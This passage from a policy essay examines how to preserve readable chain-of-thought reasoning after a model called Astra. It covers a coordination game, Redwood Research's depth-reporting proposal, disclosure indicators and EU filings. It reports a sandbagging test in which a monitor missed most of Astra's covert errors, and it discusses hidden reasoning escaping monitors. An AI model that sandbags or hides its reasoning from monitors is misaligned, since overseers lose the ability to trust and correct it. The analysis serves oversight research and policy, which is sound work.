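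Astra gives a rough idea of how much degradation OpenAI will accept. Pachocki made his pledge at Astra's launch, so he presumably thought Astra was still acceptable. Yet in the sandbagging test described earlier, a monitor that caught nearly all of Sol's covert errors missed most of Astra's. Either OpenAI's unstated level allows a drop of that size in this test, or the company gave more weight to other evidence, such as the monitors that also saw actions. The difference matters a great deal for automated alignment research, because sandbagged research may leave nothing suspicious in the actions.

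The more precise promise is also harder for outsiders to check. Davies and Bearman scored 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on how well a third party could verify them. Training pressure on the chain of thought scored 1, and details of a model's basic architecture scored 3. An outsider would need the records of every training run to confirm that no grader ever saw the reasoning, while an expert with access to the design could establish how many times a model loops. The scores are their own judgements, and they did not define the middle of the scale, but the difference is plausible, since even OpenAI, with full access to its own training, discovered some accidental grading of reasoning only after it had happened.

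### The coordination problem

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep their models' reasoning readable. The numbers in this invented example measure how good each outcome is for each developer, counting both profit and safety.

| | B keeps readable reasoning | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps readable reasoning** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 12 |
| **A drops it** | A gets 12, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

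If B keeps readable reasoning, A gets 12 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops it, A gets 4 by dropping it too and 3 by keeping it. So A does better by dropping it whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore drop it and get 4 each, although they would each get 10 if both kept it.

A promise changes this only if breaking it is costly. Let *p* be the chance that outsiders discover a developer has dropped readable reasoning, and *F* the cost to the developer if they do, such as a fine or lost customers. While B keeps its promise, A does better by keeping its own if

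12 − p·F < 10, so p·F > 2.

If the cost is 4, outsiders would have to discover more than half of all violations, and even a large fine has no effect if nobody can inspect the models.

The example assumes that a developer gains from dropping readable reasoning even after counting the harm to its own safety work. That may be wrong for OpenAI and Anthropic, which hope to use readable reasoning to check their automated researchers. If dropping it alone gave a developer 9 instead of 12, neither developer would want to drop it first. But if A came to expect B to drop it, A would still get more by dropping it too (4) than by keeping it (3), so a rumour might be enough to make both drop it.

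In September, several people worried that AI companies might race into building models that are hard to monitor. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Pachocki as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". *Astra is hard to monitor* warns that competitors might start such a race just because they believe OpenAI is already in one, and favours preventing it with rules if necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. According to Kahn, Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, and said it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

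The right remedy depends on which version of the example is closer to the truth. If a developer would lose by being the only one to drop readable reasoning, trustworthy information about what the others are doing could be enough to persuade developers to keep it. If a developer would gain, there also needs to be a penalty for dropping it.

Estimates of that gain differ widely. Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary models with 50% to 90% less computing power, so a developer that refused to loop would need two to ten times as much computation to match them. The September study that Raschka described found that looping saved 6.8% to 18% of training computation, so a developer that refused would need about 7% to 22% more. A company might accept using 7% more computation for the sake of safety, but it would probably not accept using ten times as much for long.

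Looping also hides part of the reasoning from competitors who want to train on it. Kahn mentions this as another attraction, since American companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models' reasoning steps. OpenAI already withholds the raw reasoning text from users, so looping may add little protection.

### Voluntary agreements, laws and treaties

Delaney, Guest and Araujo described this coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* in 2025, a year before Astra. They considered voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. They argue that the choice depends on the size of the "monitorability tax", which they define as the overall cost to a developer of preserving monitorability compared with the benefit to society. OpenAI uses the term more narrowly, for the extra computation that a smaller, more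 readable model needs.

If keeping reasoning readable puts developers at only a small disadvantage, a voluntary agreement may hold. It is the quickest option, and developers can revise it as they learn which architectures make reasoning harder to read. But companies that sign can also leave, and they have most reason to when a new method brings a large improvement. Pachocki seems to accept that voluntary restraint is temporary. He expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until developers share "safety bars", which he wants to be mandatory and enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that he told journalists OpenAI was talking to outside organisations about "potential concrete standards".

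A law could impose a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain, but legislators would have to define forbidden architectures in a field that changes every few months. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* raises the possibility that if they banned looped transformers, a developer could get the same depth by stacking ordinary layers. A broad ban on reasoning without text would cover every language model. A legal limit would therefore need some measure of how much a model can do without text.

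A national law also leaves foreign developers free to benefit from less readable reasoning, and an international agreement would need inspections that competing governments accept. Delaney and colleagues sketch ways to verify compliance with each kind of arrangement, and recommend that governments start building the means to do so before agreeing on any rules. Preparing early could waste some money on inspectors if no rules follow, but waiting could leave governments with an agreed limit that nobody can check.

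The other recommendations are that developers publish evaluations of monitorability and that outside researchers look for ways to monitor and control models with new architectures. This research would be useful if developers failed to coordinate. It could also make them less likely to coordinate, because a developer that expects someone to learn to read its model's vectors has less reason to keep the model reasoning in text.

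### Redwood Research's reporting proposal

Redwood Research published its proposal on 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release. The proposal asks companies to publish enough for outsiders to see how much hidden reasoning their models could do, and to explain how they decide what to build. It does not ask them to give up any architecture.

Companies would report the opaque serial depth of their models, meaning the longest computation a model can do without readable text. They could express it as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated in the same way. If the open model has a depth of 8,600 and the company's model 25,800, the company would report 3. Pachocki's statement that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4 is a similar comparison, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so nobody outside OpenAI can convert the statement into a number of steps.

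Redwood Research proposes that outside evaluators verify the figures without seeing the design. The evaluators would interview employees, who could also report false claims to them directly. This protects trade secrets better than handing over the architecture, but it depends on employees being willing to speak. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three researchers, about three weeks after the proposal appeared, may make others more cautious about discussing monitorability with outsiders.

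Depth alone can mislead, as the research on looped models suggested, so Redwood Research offers another measure. A company could compare how much a new method improves a model with written reasoning and without it. Suppose in earlier models, each point gained without written reasoning came with about one point of overall ability. If a new architecture adds two points overall and six without written reasoning, four of those six points are above the trend. This excess would be a warning even if depth had barely changed. The comparison would also detect better silent reasoning that came from pretraining, which measuring depth would not.

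The proposal covers any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, whether it is released or an internal prototype. Covering prototypes matters for automated alignment research because a company may use its automated researcher internally long before it sells anything similar. Redwood Research also notes that a company can abandon a hard-to-monitor architecture more easily early in its development. Under these rules, people might have learned about Astra's design from OpenAI while the model was still a prototype, instead of from an anonymous source days before the release.

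Companies would also share their evidence on monitorability about every six months, and outside experts would review the full results and run their own experiments. Each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Ideally, it would also disclose roughly how much of its research computing and staff it devotes to risky architectures, and publish any change to the policy. A company could still write a permissive policy, but it would have to make its position clear before a release.

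Redwood Research admits that this would involve sharing some intellectual property, and would let companies redact parts of what they publish. The harder objection is that a published figure can alarm competitors as well as reassure them. Competitors have less reason to drop readable reasoning if a company reports that its depth has not changed, but if it reports that depth has tripled in a model that leads every benchmark, they learn that the method works. Secrecy would not prevent this for long, though, since the news about Astra leaked anyway, without the figures that might have calmed people.

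### Five indicators and an audit

Davies and Bearman, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treat CoT monitoring as depending on several conditions, all of which must hold. The reasoning must exist and be necessary for complex work, people must be able to read it, it must reflect the model's computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning must help more than watching actions alone. They recommend one disclosure for each condition. They checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026 and gave all three companies the same marks.

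| Indicator | What a developer would disclose | Marks for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | Average legibility, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests, before and after the later stages of training | Partial |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | Partial |
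| Uplift | How much reading the reasoning improves monitoring | Full |

The marks measure openness. A company gets full marks for uplift if it reports that reading the reasoning hardly helps.

Reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways, so researchers need several tests for faithfulness. Besides planting hints, they can alter the reasoning and check whether the answer gets worse, which shows whether the model needed the content of that reasoning. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording may have carried hidden information.

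Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set of five indicators is feasible because at least one company has reported each. But by their own marks, every company's disclosure is partial for four of the five, often because it covers a single method or appears in a research paper instead of a system card. Their audit shows that companies can report something on each indicator, but not that any of them would accept the full version, least of all for architecture, which the two scored low on developers' willingness to disclose.

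Davies and Bearman also leave each developer free to choose its tests, as the researchers they consulted advised. This makes it harder to train a model to do well on one known test, and lets developers adopt better methods. But Davies and Bearman also complain that different methods prevent people from comparing companies, and their proposal would allow that to continue. Developers could reduce this problem by running one common test alongside their own.

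The first indicator is the most useful, because outsiders cannot repeat the other tests without the reasoning. It is also the most sensitive, because competitors could train on the raw text and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman would therefore restrict access to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified evaluators. Several developers have already given METR raw chains of thought from internal models, for a risk assessment in early 2026. Restricted access also addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern that a company that publishes reasoning might start to tidy it for the public.

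Disclosure is supposed to make a decline in readability embarrassing for a company. OpenAI's figures on Astra attracted criticism, including from the US senator Chris Van Hollen, but the company released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that concern for reputation may not be enough. Voluntary disclosure can even make a company that publishes detailed bad results look worse than one that runs no tests. Requiring the same disclosures from every company would remove the advantage of not testing.

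In an essay that Davies and Bearman summarise, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan propose going further than disclosure. They want developers to show that any move away from readable reasoning does not make a model harder to monitor, and they would preserve transparent architectures through commitments or possibly regulation. Small changes may each pass such a test while together making models much harder to monitor, so developers would have to compare every new model with a fixed earlier one.

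### Reporting to the EU

In Europe, companies could give such information to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, writes that the EU's code of practice for AI turns the 2025 position paper's request to evaluate and report monitorability into a filing to this office. Confidential filings could ease the conflict over trade secrets, because a company can tell a regulator things it would not tell its competitors.

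A confidential report is less useful for coordination, because it cannot reassure other developers who never see it. The AI Office could help by publishing a comparison of the reports that leaves out the designs. But if the office only collects reports, a developer can accurately report a steep decline in readability and carry on. It is also uncertain how much the office would learn about an automated researcher that a company used only internally and never offered to customers in Europe.

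### Developers outside the agreement

The commitments so far come mainly from a few American companies and Google DeepMind. Any agreement between them would be weaker if a developer elsewhere dropped readable reasoning, became much more efficient and caught up. This is a serious objection to an agreement if the savings in computation are near the top of the range that Kahn reports. If they are near the bottom, a company could lose more by being unable to check its own models than by paying for the extra computation.

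Foreign models may also be easier to inspect than American ones when their developers release the weights. Researchers can calculate an open model's depth and read all of its reasoning. That is how they know that Nanbeige4.2-3B loops twice, while OpenAI has still not plainly confirmed whether Astra loops at all. Private models are harder to verify in any country, and an automated alignment researcher would probably be private.

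A competitor's choice also does not change what a laboratory needs in order to trust its own research. If OpenAI could no longer tell whether its automated researcher was working in good faith, a foreign developer having the same problem would not help. Competition may pressure a company to use the researcher anyway, but the company would have less reason to believe the results.
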